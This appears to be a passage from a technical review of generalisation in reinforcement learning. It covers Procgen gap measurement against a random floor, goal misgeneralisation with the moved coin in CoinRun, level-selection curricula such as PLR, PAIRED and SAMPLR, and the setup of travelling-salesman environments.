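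Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied physical properties such as mass, length and friction. They class these as changes to the transitions, but because the environment sets the values at reset, they also count as part of the initial state. Each of their six control tasks has three versions. For the length of a pendulum, they are:

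- **Deterministic:** always 1.
- **Random:** anywhere from 0.75 to 1.25.
- **Extreme:** from 0.5 to 0.75, or from 1.25 to 1.5.

Each score measures how often agents reached a fixed goal, such as walking 20 metres. The "default" score comes from training and testing on the deterministic version, and the "interpolation" score from training and testing on the random version. The "extrapolation" score combines three tests outside the training range: deterministic to random, deterministic to extreme, and random to extreme. A2C scored 78%, 77% and 64% respectively, and PPO scored 78%, 71% and 48%. On a hopping-robot task, PPO scored 86%, 40% and 10%.

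Two choices in the study affect how reliable this comparison is. The extrapolation score is a geometric mean, which a single bad result can lower sharply. Success rates of 80%, 50% and 5% average 45%, but their geometric mean is 27%. The team also chose the ranges by hand so that a PPO agent trained on the deterministic version would struggle at the corners of the random range and fail at the far corners of the extreme one. PPO's larger drop may therefore be partly due to the choice of ranges.

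### The moved coin

An agent can also keep its skills outside the training range but use them for the wrong purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a PPO agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. The coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the team moved it to a random reachable spot. The agent still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

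Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent acts competently but appears to pursue a goal other than the one the reward expresses. They distinguish it from capability failure, where the agent dies or gets stuck. The generalisation gap doesn't show which failure occurred, since both lower the return.

The standard CoinRun test could not have revealed the problem. OpenAI's generator always puts the coin at the far right, so a policy that runs to the right-hand end and one that goes to the coin will both collect it in every level, provided they are equally good at avoiding obstacles. Hence v_right(s) = v_coin(s) for every state s with μ(s) > 0. The two policies have the same training and held-out scores, and so the same gap between them, whether the training set has 500 levels or 100,000. New seeds change the pits and enemies but never put the coin in the middle. To separate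 the two goals, the generator must be changed so that levels with the coin in the middle have some probability under ρ.

For the same reason, the training reward gave the agent no incentive to prefer the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Randomising its position in only 2% of levels greatly improved the results, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were.

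The success rate alone can make an agent's behaviour look better than it is. In *CoinRun* (2023), another paper on the moved coin, an agent trained with coins at the end of the level collected 59.13% of the moved ones. A baseline agent collected 55.50%, because a moved coin often lies on the way to the end. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

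If, as the 55.50% suggests, a policy that ignores the coin still gets it in about half the levels with randomly placed coins, then using such levels for 2% of training reduces that policy's training reward by only about 1%. That small difference was enough to change much of what the agents learned.

The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply running right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin had no clear effect on those values. So two parts of the same network had learned different substitutes for the coin.

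The team found similar behaviour in other games:

- In a maze where the cheese always lay in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner even after the team had moved the cheese. Scattering the cheese over a small region near the corner during training wasn't enough to fix this. The agent relied on location until the region was quite large, which makes the CoinRun result with 20% of the level look like a favourable case.
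- An agent earned its reward by opening chests with keys. It had trained with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it collected them all before opening the last chest, although half were useless.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither answer is wrong here, because nothing in training had determined whether colour or shape mattered.

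### The random floor

Keshari (2026) argues in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that researchers should compare every generalisation gap with a "random floor", the return that a policy choosing actions uniformly at random gets on the same levels. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels in each of eight Procgen games for 8 million steps, then scored them on 100 held-out levels. Keshari did six training runs per game.

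The study also compared two ways of using a trained policy. An evaluator can draw actions with the policy's own probabilities (sampled play) or always take the most probable one (greedy play). These are results for five of the games, with both gaps included:

| Game | Random floor | Held-out, sampled | Held-out, greedy | Gap, sampled | Gap, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.61 |
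| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 | 0.71 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 | −1.26 |

In Miner, the same networks scored five times the random floor with sampled play and about half the floor with greedy play. Greedy play had the smaller gap between training and unseen levels because it failed on training levels too, so comparing gaps alone would wrongly favour it. In FruitBot, greedy play scored higher than sampled play in all six runs, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

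Greedy play can do worse than chance if it repeats a losing sequence of moves that random play would eventually break out of. Keshari considers this plausible but didn't isolate the cause. Duplicate actions could also explain the result. Several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing, so a policy can split the probability of its preferred move between duplicates and leave some other move with the highest single probability. This second explanation is less likely, because greedy play still scored below the floor in Miner and Heist when Keshari added up the probabilities of duplicate actions before choosing.

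Heist is the clearest example of why the floor matters. Keshari trained some agents for 25 million steps, with more copies of the game running in parallel. The sampled training score reached 6.94, well above the training floor of 3.54. The held-out score was 3.00, against a floor of 3.15. The agents had learned to solve many of their training levels, but in this study their performance on new levels was indistinguishable from random play. The gap of 3.94 between the training and held-out scores doesn't show this without the floor for comparison.

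Beating the random floor isn't much of an achievement in some games. Cobbe and colleagues report scores on a normalised scale,

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R_min is the return of an agent trained without seeing the screen, and R_max is roughly the highest possible return. Random play in CoinRun scores −0.34 on this scale, and Keshari's sampled agents score 0.14. They are well above chance but only slightly better than an agent that plays blind. A blind agent is therefore a stricter reference, although it takes much longer to produce than a random one.

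Keshari read the published code of twelve earlier Procgen projects to find out how they choose actions. Eleven test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their policy-gradient agents (such as PPO). In nine of them, the line that runs the test doesn't specify sampling or greedy play, and the sampling comes from a default setting or from the training loop. Six report a running average over recent episodes, which mixes results from several versions of the policy as it trains. The audit doesn't show that any published result is wrong, and these projects treat training and test levels alike. But anyone who reimplements one of them with greedy play could get very different numbers.

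Keshari's agents were weaker than the standard ones. They had less training in most games, and their mean normalised score on held-out levels was 0.19. Longer training usually concentrates a policy's probability on fewer actions, which brings sampled and greedy play closer together, as in StarPilot. The large difference in Miner may therefore be typical only of short training. Weak agents are less likely to explain the Heist result, since Cobbe and colleagues' held-out score in easy Heist ended near 2.

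### Why a trained policy can lose to a random one

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give a theoretical reason why training on a limited set of levels can produce policies that do worse than chance on new ones. They start with a guessing game in which the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and names it. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and tries again with the same picture, up to 20 times.

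On the training pictures, an agent can learn every answer. The best policy there names the right label immediately, so the agent never has to learn what to do after a mistake. Now suppose that it meets a new picture and that, given everything in its training data, the picture shows a coat with probability 0.8 and a shirt with probability 0.2. Four policies then have these average numbers of wrong guesses:

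| Policy | Wrong guesses on average |
|---|---|
| Say "coat" every time | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Choose at random every time | 1 |
| Say "coat" with probability ⅔ and "shirt" with probability ⅓ | 0.8 |
| Say "coat", then "shirt" if that was wrong | 0.2 |

"Coat" is the single guess most likely to be right, but guessing it every time is by far the worst policy, because one picture in five then uses up all 20 attempts. Random guessing is four times better. The third policy picks each label with probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right, which Ghosh and colleagues prove is the best possible policy without memory. The fourth policy also uses its earlier guesses and does better than the other three. In the team's experiment with 10,000 training images, a deep Q-network behaved like the first policy and did worse on new images than versions that changed their answer after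 a mistake.

The general form of the argument is what Ghosh and colleagues call an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, one in which the agent doesn't see the whole state. "Epistemic" means that the hidden part is something the agent could know but hasn't learned. The construction goes as follows:

1. Let D be everything the agent could observe on its training levels.
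2. Many possible environments M fit D equally well and differ only on levels outside the training set. Let P(M | D) be the probability of each, given the data.
3. At the start of each episode, draw one of these environments, and then a starting state within it. The agent sees the state but not which environment it is in.

The initial-state distribution of this larger problem is therefore

μ′(M, s) = P(M | D) · μ_M(s)

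so the agent's ignorance becomes a hidden part of the initial state. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the expected test return of any policy equals its return in this larger problem, provided that the assumed probabilities are right. Even when the real game shows the agent everything, an agent with limited training should act as though something were hidden. It should gather information and change course when its first idea fails.

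Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal in nearly every environment and still do worse on average than a random policy. In their example, the agent can "stay" for a reward of 0 or "switch". Switching gives a reward of 1 per step in one environment and −c per step in the other, which has probability ε. With ε = 0.01 and c = 199, always switching is the best policy with 99% probability, but its expected reward per step is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 199 = −1. A random policy, which switches half the time, averages −0.5. The random policy does better here only because it switches half as often, and a policy that always stays would beat both.

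This result shows that a trained policy can fall below the floor, but not how often it will. Nobody can calculate P(M | D) for a game played from images. Some direct evidence comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who trained PPO on just 50 levels of Procgen's Maze. The policy's test return fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from.

Adding randomness doesn't always help, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent should be, which varies by state. An agent in a maze much like its training mazes should follow its plan, while one in an unfamiliar maze may do better to wander. This fits Keshari's results, in which sampling helped in Miner and Heist but hurt in FruitBot.

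### One factor at a time

A new Procgen level changes the layout, background and artwork at once, so if an agent fails on it, the score doesn't show which change was responsible. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) uses a platform game with 93 settings to separate these causes. The benchmark consists of 34 pairs of configurations. In each pair, the training and test versions differ in one visual setting but have the same physics and rewards.

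With everything else fixed, a change of appearance can affect the score in only one way. Let O_ξ(o | s) be the probability that the game shows picture o in state s under the visual settings ξ. The agent's behaviour in state s is then

π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o O_ξ(o | s) · π(a | o)

The trained policy π(a | o) stays fixed while the pictures change, so the agent may jump at the edge of a pit in normal colours but walk into the same pit when the colours are altered. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that the whole difference in return comes from this change in behaviour.

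A PPO agent was trained ten times on each pair. The table gives the average success rates and how much less distance the agent covered in the changed version.

| What changed | Success, training version | Success, changed version | Loss of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own appearance | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2% |
| Distracting figures | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4% |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 | 31% |
| Colour of the platforms | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4% |
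| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 | 21% |
| Image filters, such as brightness | 0.83 | 0.11 | 12% |

The six factors, tested separately, differ greatly in their effects, and so do settings within a single factor. A test that changed all six at once would have produced a single low score without showing these differences. For example, agents trained on a black background lost 99% of their success rate against a background of random noise. Agents trained on one background image lost about 10% when it was replaced with another, and those trained on three images lost nothing.

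The distance column shows why one measure of performance isn't enough. With recoloured platforms, agents covered 96% of their usual distance but succeeded less than half as often, because they tended to fail near the end.

As with the moved coin, a policy that ignores its observations can appear to do well. One that always holds down "right" and "jump" reaches a success rate of 0.59, about the same as trained agents achieve when the game's appearance is changed. However, its average return is about −5,000 because every jump loses points, whereas trained agents usually scored between −100 and −400 in the version they had trained on.

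The benchmark probably understates the losses. For each run, Cherepanov and colleagues record the best score at any point in training, separately for the two versions, to find out whether an agent can handle the change at all. But someone deploying an agent can't pick the best point in training without access to the new conditions. The ranking of the factors also depends on the particular pairs, which the team selected after a trial run with the same kind of agent.

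Changing one factor at a time can miss failures that appear only when factors are combined. For example, an agent might succeed 90% of the time in training, 80% with red platforms, 80% in dim light and 20% with both. The separate tests would make the agent look robust, and the combined test alone wouldn't show that each change does little harm by itself. A good design tests each factor alone first, then the combinations that are likely to occur in use.

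### A protocol for reporting results

Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, compare tests under shift to car crash tests, in which the experimenter controls the impact. They point out an advantage that simulators have over most experiments. In a deterministic environment with fixed seeds, a second run without the shift shows exactly what the same agent would have done otherwise. Together with the results above, this suggests eight steps:

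1. **Publish the levels.** Give the generator's version and settings, and the seeds for training and testing.
2. **Score one finished policy.** Choose the checkpoint without looking at test results, then run it on the training levels and on held-out levels from the same generator.
3. **State how the agent picks actions.** Use the same rule on both sets of levels. If the policy is far from certain of its choices, report both sampled and greedy play.
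4. **Measure the floor.** Run a random policy on both sets. Where possible, add a policy that can't see the screen.
5. **Change the generator.** Look for anything that always accompanies the reward in training, such as the position of the coin, and separate the two. Change one setting at a time, then test combinations.
6. **Run the controls.** Test the same agent with the same seeds but without the shift. Also train a reference agent on the shifted levels, to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty.
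7. **Record what happened as well as the return.** Count how often the agent died, got stuck, reached the end or collected the coin.
8. **Use enough runs and levels.** Fujimoto and colleagues suggest ten random seeds. If an agent solves about 60% of levels, the standard error of that figure is about 5 percentage points with 100 levels and 0.5 points with 10,000. Decide on the statistical tests in advance, and correct them for the number of games.

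The choice of levels in the last step can determine whether a difference is statistically significant. Keshari compared two network designs in Heist on three random draws of levels, and the p-value for the difference in held-out score ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. A researcher who had used only the draw that gave 0.028 might have reported a significant improvement.

The basic result fits on a few lines. For Keshari's longer Heist experiment, it would be:

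- **Training:** PPO, 200 easy levels, 25 million steps, 12 runs
- **Evaluation:** final checkpoint, sampled actions
- **Training levels:** 6.94 (random floor 3.54)
- **Held-out levels:** 3.00 (random floor 3.15)
- **Generalisation gap:** 3.94

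## Choosing which initial states to train on

The test distribution ρ has to match the conditions of interest, but a researcher can train on any distribution μ that produces a good agent. The best μ often differs from ρ. Some methods fix μ before training, while others change it as the agent improves. A training distribution that changes in this way is called a curriculum.

### Restart distributions

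The least adaptive method is to start some episodes in states that the agent would rarely reach by itself. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) calls the distribution of these starting states a restart distribution, μ. The researcher chooses μ, and the simulator can place the agent in a state drawn from it. This requires much less knowledge than writing out a full table of transition probabilities, but the simulator must be able to restart in any state.

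Their example is a corridor with a goal at the right-hand end, where two of the three actions lead left and only one leads right. In a corridor of n cells, an agent that starts at the left-hand end and acts at random needs 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) moves on average to reach the goal. That is 78 moves for five cells and about 3 × 10¹⁵ for 50. Until the agent reaches the goal, it has no reward to learn from. If episodes in the 50-cell corridor instead start equally often in each of the 49 cells other than the goal, one in 49 starts next to the goal. A random first move from there reaches the goal a third of the time, so about one episode in 147 earns the reward on its first move. The agent can then learn what to do in the cell next to the goal, then in the one before it, and so on.

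An agent can also stop visiting a state because of what it learns elsewhere. In a second example, the agent initially spends 20% of its time in one of two states. As it learns to stay in the other, that share falls to as little as one in ten million, and the agent almost stops learning about the first.

Kakade and Langford prove that their algorithm finishes within a limited number of updates whatever μ is, but the quality of the final policy depends on μ through the mismatch coefficient. They suggest using prior knowledge of which states a good policy visits to choose μ, and mixing in some starts from ρ.

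The initial-state distribution μ can affect which policy is best when the agent is restricted to a limited class of policies. Such an agent may have to do worse in some states to do better in others, and μ determines which states count most. This trade-off arises when the network is too small or the agent can see only part of the state.

### Domain randomisation

In domain randomisation, the designer chooses a range for each setting, such as floor friction or obstacle positions, and the reset function draws new values from those ranges for every episode, usually uniformly. The designer doesn't need to list useful states.

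Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that a good average over random settings doesn't guarantee good performance on a difficult one. Random draws also rarely produce structure. If each cell of a grid is a block with probability ¼, a given row of ten cells forms a wall with exactly one gap in about one of every 35,000 grids. An agent trained on such grids learns to walk around scattered blocks but hardly ever has to search for a gap.

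A program that picks the levels where the agent scores lowest will pick unsolvable ones, such as a maze with a walled-in goal, and the agent learns nothing from those.

### Regret

Dennis and colleagues introduced the term "unsupervised environment design" for methods in which the designer lists the settings that can vary and a program chooses the distribution over them to suit the agent's current policy. They proposed choosing levels by regret, the return that the agent loses compared with the best policy for that level:

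regret(π, s) = max_π′ v_π′(s) − v_π(s)

In the five-cell corridor, the policy that goes right everywhere except in cell 2 has a regret of 1 when starting in cell 1 or 2, and 0 when starting in cell 3 or 4. Every policy has a regret of 0 on an unsolvable level, so selecting levels for high regret does not favour unsolvable ones.

The best possible return on a new level is usually unknown. PAIRED, a method from Dennis and colleagues, estimates it with a second agent. A designer network builds a level, and both agents play it several times. The estimated regret is the second agent's best return minus the main agent's average return. The designer and the second agent train to increase this number, and the main agent trains to reduce it. Once the main agent can solve the easy levels, the designer has to build harder ones that the second agent can still solve.

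### Prioritized Level Replay

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) doesn't build levels. It chooses which existing ones to play again, so it works with any generator that can reproduce a level from a seed. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, describe this loop:

1. Before each episode, decide at random whether to play a new level or replay an old one. With a fixed training set, the chance of a replay equals the share of levels already played.
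2. For a new level, draw one uniformly from those not yet played. For a replay, draw one using the probabilities given below.
3. Play the episode with the current policy and use the experience to train the agent.
4. Score the level by how badly the agent predicted its own return.
5. Store the score and the episode number, then go back to step 1.

The score uses the agent's value estimate V(s), its prediction of the return from state s. At each step the prediction error is δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where rₜ is the reward. The score for an episode of T steps is

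S = (1/T) Σₜ | Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ |

where λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count. A level that the agent always solves gets a low score because the agent predicts its success correctly. A level that is far too hard also gets a low score, because the agent correctly predicts failure. The highest scores go to levels that the agent has only begun to solve.

The levels are then ranked from the highest score to the lowest. If c is the current episode number and Cᵢ is the episode in which level i was last played, the probability of replaying level i is

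P(i) = (1 − w) · (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + w · (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

The second part favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a while, since their scores describe an older policy. With the settings that the team used for Procgen (β = 0.1 and w = 0.1), three levels might have these chances:

| Level | Rank | Episodes since last played | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 90.4% |
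| B | 2 | 4 | 2.1% |
| C | 3 | 15 | 7.5% |

Level A keeps its high chance of being selected only while the agent continues to predict poorly there. Level C has the lowest score but is selected sooner than level B.

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) raised the average normalised test return by 28% over uniform sampling when agents trained on 200 easy levels of each Procgen game and were tested on unseen levels. The gains were significant in 10 of the 16 games. The return rose from 3.7 to 10.9 in BigFish but only from 2.8 to 2.9 in Heist. The gains disappeared when PLR sampled levels by their scores alone or by the time since their last visit alone.

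A replay method can change how often the agent meets a level, but it can't add levels that the generator never produces. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) notes that PLR can replay only levels that it has already sampled. Replay alone would therefore never have moved the coin in CoinRun. *TRACED* (2025) describes ACCEL, which avoids this limit by making small changes to high-regret levels, such as adding or removing a block.

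### What the minimax-regret guarantee requires

The theory treats training as a game between the agent and the program that chooses levels. A Nash equilibrium is a point where neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If training reaches one, the agent has a minimax-regret policy, which means that its largest regret on any level is as small as possible:

π ∈ argmin_π′ max_s regret(π′, s)

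Dennis and colleagues show that in tasks with a clear difference between success and failure, a minimax-regret policy succeeds on every solvable level, provided that a single policy can do so. Suppose successes score 8 to 10 and failures 0 to 2. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level never has a regret above 2, while a policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least 6 there and so can't be the minimax-regret policy. The argument works only if the gap between success and failure scores is wider than the range of scores within each outcome.

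Ordinary PLR has a weaker guarantee because the agent also trains on new random levels. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) proved that, at equilibrium, its worst-case regret is within 2B(1 − p) of the minimum, where p is the probability of a replay and B is the range of possible returns. If returns run from 0 to 1 and half the episodes are replays, this limit is 1, which is the largest possible regret, so it guarantees nothing. In their robust version of PLR, the agent plays new levels only to score them and trains only on replays. This removes the 2B(1 − p) term but gives the agent less training data.

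These guarantees depend on reaching the equilibrium. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unlikely when both sides are neural networks. They also describe regret that no training can remove. If randomness or missing information limits an agent to a return of 0.7 on a level where the formula uses 1 as the best return, its regret stays at 0.3 or more, and the program may keep choosing that level even though the agent has nothing left to learn there.

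The guarantee also assumes exact regret, but robust PLR has to estimate it. One estimate is the highest return so far on a level minus the agent's predicted return. If the agent has never solved the level, this estimate can be close to 0 even when the true regret is 1.

*No Regrets* (2024) attributes the disappointing results of regret-based methods to such estimates. It replaces regret with "learnability", the agent's success rate multiplied by its failure rate, which is highest when the agent solves a level half the time. In a simulated navigation task, learnability gave about the same average success as other methods but did better on the hardest levels. Nearly exact regret, calculated with the help of a filter that removed unsolvable levels, did as well as learnability.

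### Curricula against random sampling

Monette and colleagues developed a method that stores a list of levels, gives each one a probability, and adjusts these probabilities gradually while the agent trains. A bonus for spreading the probability keeps it from concentrating on a single level. They prove that the method converges to a policy that small changes can't noticeably improve, though a much better policy may still exist. The proof requires a fixed list of levels and a sufficiently smooth network. In the experiments, they dropped some of the proof's assumptions to get better performance, so the proof doesn't fully cover the version they tested.

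They compared this version with random sampling and earlier curricula in grid mazes, a more varied set of grid tasks called XLand-Minigrid, and the survival game Craftax. The largest gain came in XLand-Minigrid, but only when the method scored levels by learnability. In the mazes, where they could calculate regret exactly, choosing levels by regret gave by far the best results on the hardest solvable levels. They add that random sampling can compete with curricula in simple environments but falls behind in complex ones, and that replay methods tend to work best when the agent also trains on some unfiltered random levels. Robust PLR's theory recommends against training on those unfiltered levels.

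The results of random sampling, however, depend on the range sampled. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) tested this on five simulated four-legged robots. Eight numbers describe the terrain, including slope, stair height and gap width. A difficulty factor d scales the terrain from flat ground (d = 0) to the unchanged level (d = 1). The team trained the same kind of PPO agent with 14 methods, five times per robot, for a fixed number of simulated steps.

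The table gives success rates for two robots, Unitree's Go1 and Google's Barkour. The random levels have d = 0.25. The held-out terrain, which no method trained on, consists of stairs, slopes, trenches and other regular shapes.

| Training levels | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, full difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
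| Uniform, d = 0.1 | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Uniform, random d from 0 to 1 | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Robust PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

Robust PLR beat uniform sampling at full difficulty on both robots, by 11.0 points on Go1's random levels. But random sampling from easy levels, which uses no scores or replay, beat robust PLR by 15.7 points on those Go1 levels. Comparing robust PLR only with full-difficulty sampling would have overstated the curriculum's benefit.

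On the held-out terrain, the terrain curriculum did 7.2 points better than easy random levels on Go1 and 14.5 points better on Barkour. This simple method from robotics practice moves a group of robots to harder ground when at least half succeed, and to easier ground when they cover less than half the distance they were told to cover.

Gilewicz and colleagues made 20 comparisons, using four sets of levels for each of the five robots. In each, they identified the methods that were not significantly worse than the best one. The terrain curriculum met this standard 13 times and ACCEL 11 times. Robust PLR and uniform sampling at full difficulty never did. Uniform sampling fell short even on the full-difficulty levels, which came from its training distribution. Training directly on ρ therefore does not always produce the best agent for ρ.

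The rankings are specific to this amount of training, since agents on Go1 and Barkour were still improving after a billion steps. They also depend on how much results varied across each method's five runs. On the W01-TEK robot, one version of PAIRED averaged 70% and counted among the best methods because its results varied so widely, while training on easy random levels averaged 90% but did not count among the best.

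### When a curriculum changes hidden odds

A curriculum changes how often each initial state occurs. If this changes the odds of something the agent can't see, the agent can learn the wrong decision. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift.

In a simple example, an agent at a fork must go left or right to find a hidden prize. The prize is on the left with probability 0.8, where it gives a reward of 1, or on the right with probability 0.2, where it gives a reward of 2. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for going left and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for going right, so the agent should go left. Its regret is then 0 when the prize is on the left and 2 when it is on the right. A curriculum that selects levels for high regret will therefore replay those with the prize on the right.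 The table shows the effect of increasing their share.

| Training odds (left, right) | Left pays in training | Right pays in training | Agent learns to go | Return in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | left | 0.8 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | left | 0.8 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | right | 0.4 |

The last curriculum raises the agent's training return from 0.8 to 1.2 but halves its return in use. More training wouldn't help, because going right is the correct decision under the training odds. The correct decision switches to going right when the probability of "left" falls below 2 / (1 + 2) = ⅔, which isn't far from the true 0.8.

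The minimax-regret guarantee doesn't prevent this loss. At the equilibrium of this game, the prize is on the left in two-thirds of the levels, and the agent goes left a third of the time. Its regret is ⅔ wherever the prize is, the lowest possible worst-case regret. But in use its return is only 0.53, a third less than it would earn by always going left.

Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms with locked doors and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple is correct with probability 0.7 and gives a reward of 3; otherwise the banana is correct and gives a reward of 10. The apple is worth 2.1 on average and the banana 3.0, so the agent should always eat the banana. Robust PLR did worse than random sampling because the share of its training levels in which the apple was correct kept rising and falling, which kept changing the better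 choice. When the team let the curriculum control the rooms but drew the correct fruit with its true probability, the agent learned to eat the banana and handled more rooms.

### Why visible variables are safer

The curriculum could safely change the number of rooms because the agent can see the rooms. Let c be a setting of the level, and let h be everything the agent has observed and done so far. The value of a policy from that point is

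v(π | h) = Σ_c P(c | h) · v(π | h, c), where P(c | h) ∝ P(c) · P(h | c)

A curriculum changes P(c), the probability of each setting c during training. If the agent's history h already reveals c, this change doesn't affect P(c | h), which is 1 for the true setting and 0 for the others. For example, if a sign at a fork always shows where the prize is, following the sign is the best policy however often the prize is on each side. This holds only if every setting that occurs in use has a nonzero probability in training.

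Partial information is enough if the sign is right 90% of the time, because following it is best under both the true odds and the 0.4–0.6 curriculum. If the sign is right only 60% of the time, the agent should ignore it and always go left, but the curriculum teaches it to always go right.

Changing how often each value of a visible variable occurs still carries some risk. An agent with a small network or little training time may do badly in situations that the curriculum has made rare, even if it can recognise them.

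### Correcting the bias

The simplest correction is to keep hidden variables out of the curriculum and draw them at their true odds, as in the fruit game. But the agent then gets little practice with rare hidden conditions. In Jiang and colleagues' second experiment, a car drives on tracks with invisible black ice. On average, about 6% of the tiles are icy, but the share varies between tracks, and sampling at the true odds seldom produces a very icy one.

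Their method, SAMPLR, lets the curriculum choose icy tracks but changes what the agent learns from them:

1. The curriculum picks a track, and the agent drives on it.
2. At each step, the program uses the true odds and the tiles already driven over to work out how likely ice is on the remaining ones.
3. A second simulator copies the car's exact physical state and redraws the ice on those remaining tiles with that probability.
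4. The second simulator carries out the agent's action, and the agent learns from the resulting reward and next state.
5. The first simulator continues along the original track.

The team models the share of icy tiles with a Beta(1, 15) distribution. If five of the first ten tiles are icy, the expected share among the remaining tiles is (1 + 5) / (16 + 10), or 23%. The agent practises on ice it would otherwise rarely meet, but it doesn't learn to expect ice on an ordinary day. At the fork, the same correction would redraw the prize's location with probability 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, so going left would again be worth 0.8 even if the curriculum had put most prizes on the right.

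The team trained each method ten times and tested the agents on Formula 1 tracks that were longer and more complex than the training tracks. These are the average returns:

| Method | True odds of ice | 40% ice | 60% ice | 80% ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 581 | 95 | −76 | −131 |
| Robust PLR | 543 | 43 | −115 | −151 |
| Robust PLR, ice at true odds | 618 | 75 | −79 | −139 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 | −1 | −111 |

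SAMPLR matched the simple correction at the true odds and beat every other method on the icier tracks. Uncorrected PLR came last in every column. It showed the agent less ice than random sampling did. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because ice-free tracks offer higher returns and therefore more room for regret.

SAMPLR needs the true odds and a simulator that can be set to an exact state. The experiment used the exact formula for the ice and a perfect copy of the simulator, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with estimated odds or a learned model.

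Replaying levels by seed can easily introduce this bias by accident, because one seed often fixes both what the agent can see and what it can't. If a seed sets both the walls of a maze and an invisible slippery patch, replaying that maze also replays the patch. A custom generator can avoid this by taking two random keys, one for the visible layout and one for everything hidden. The curriculum then replays only the layout key, and the reset function draws a new hidden key each time. If the hidden part depends on the layout, the generator has to sample it from its distribution given that layout.

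## Routing problems: from synthetic maps to real ones

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In the reinforcement-learning version, a reset function starts each episode by drawing a map, meaning the coordinates of every city, from the initial-state distribution μ. At each step, the agent picks a city it hasn't visited yet, and after the last one it goes back to the starting city. Its return is minus the length of the tour. Drawing the map is the only random part of the environment, so researchers can change μ without having to account for other randomness in the environment.

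Bonnet and colleagues point out that problems like this have no canonical distribution of instances. Jumanji's default generator scatters the cities uniformly over a unit square. In *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem*, Li, Bae and colleagues (2025) observe that most neural solvers also train on uniform maps. Uniform maps are only a convention. They are easy to produce in any quantity, but delivery customers live along streets, and the holes in a circuit board sit in rows.

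In practice, an agent trained on uniformly generated maps never sees a clustered one, even though the generator can produce any arrangement of cities and clustered maps are therefore in the support of μ. The chance that all 50 cities fall in the left half of the square is 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in 10¹⁵, while a long training run covers a few million maps. For routing on a flat map, how often training produces a kind of map therefore matters more than whether it could.

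### The optimality gap

A tour length means little without the length of the best tour on the same map. The optimality gap compares the two:

gap = (L − L*) / L*

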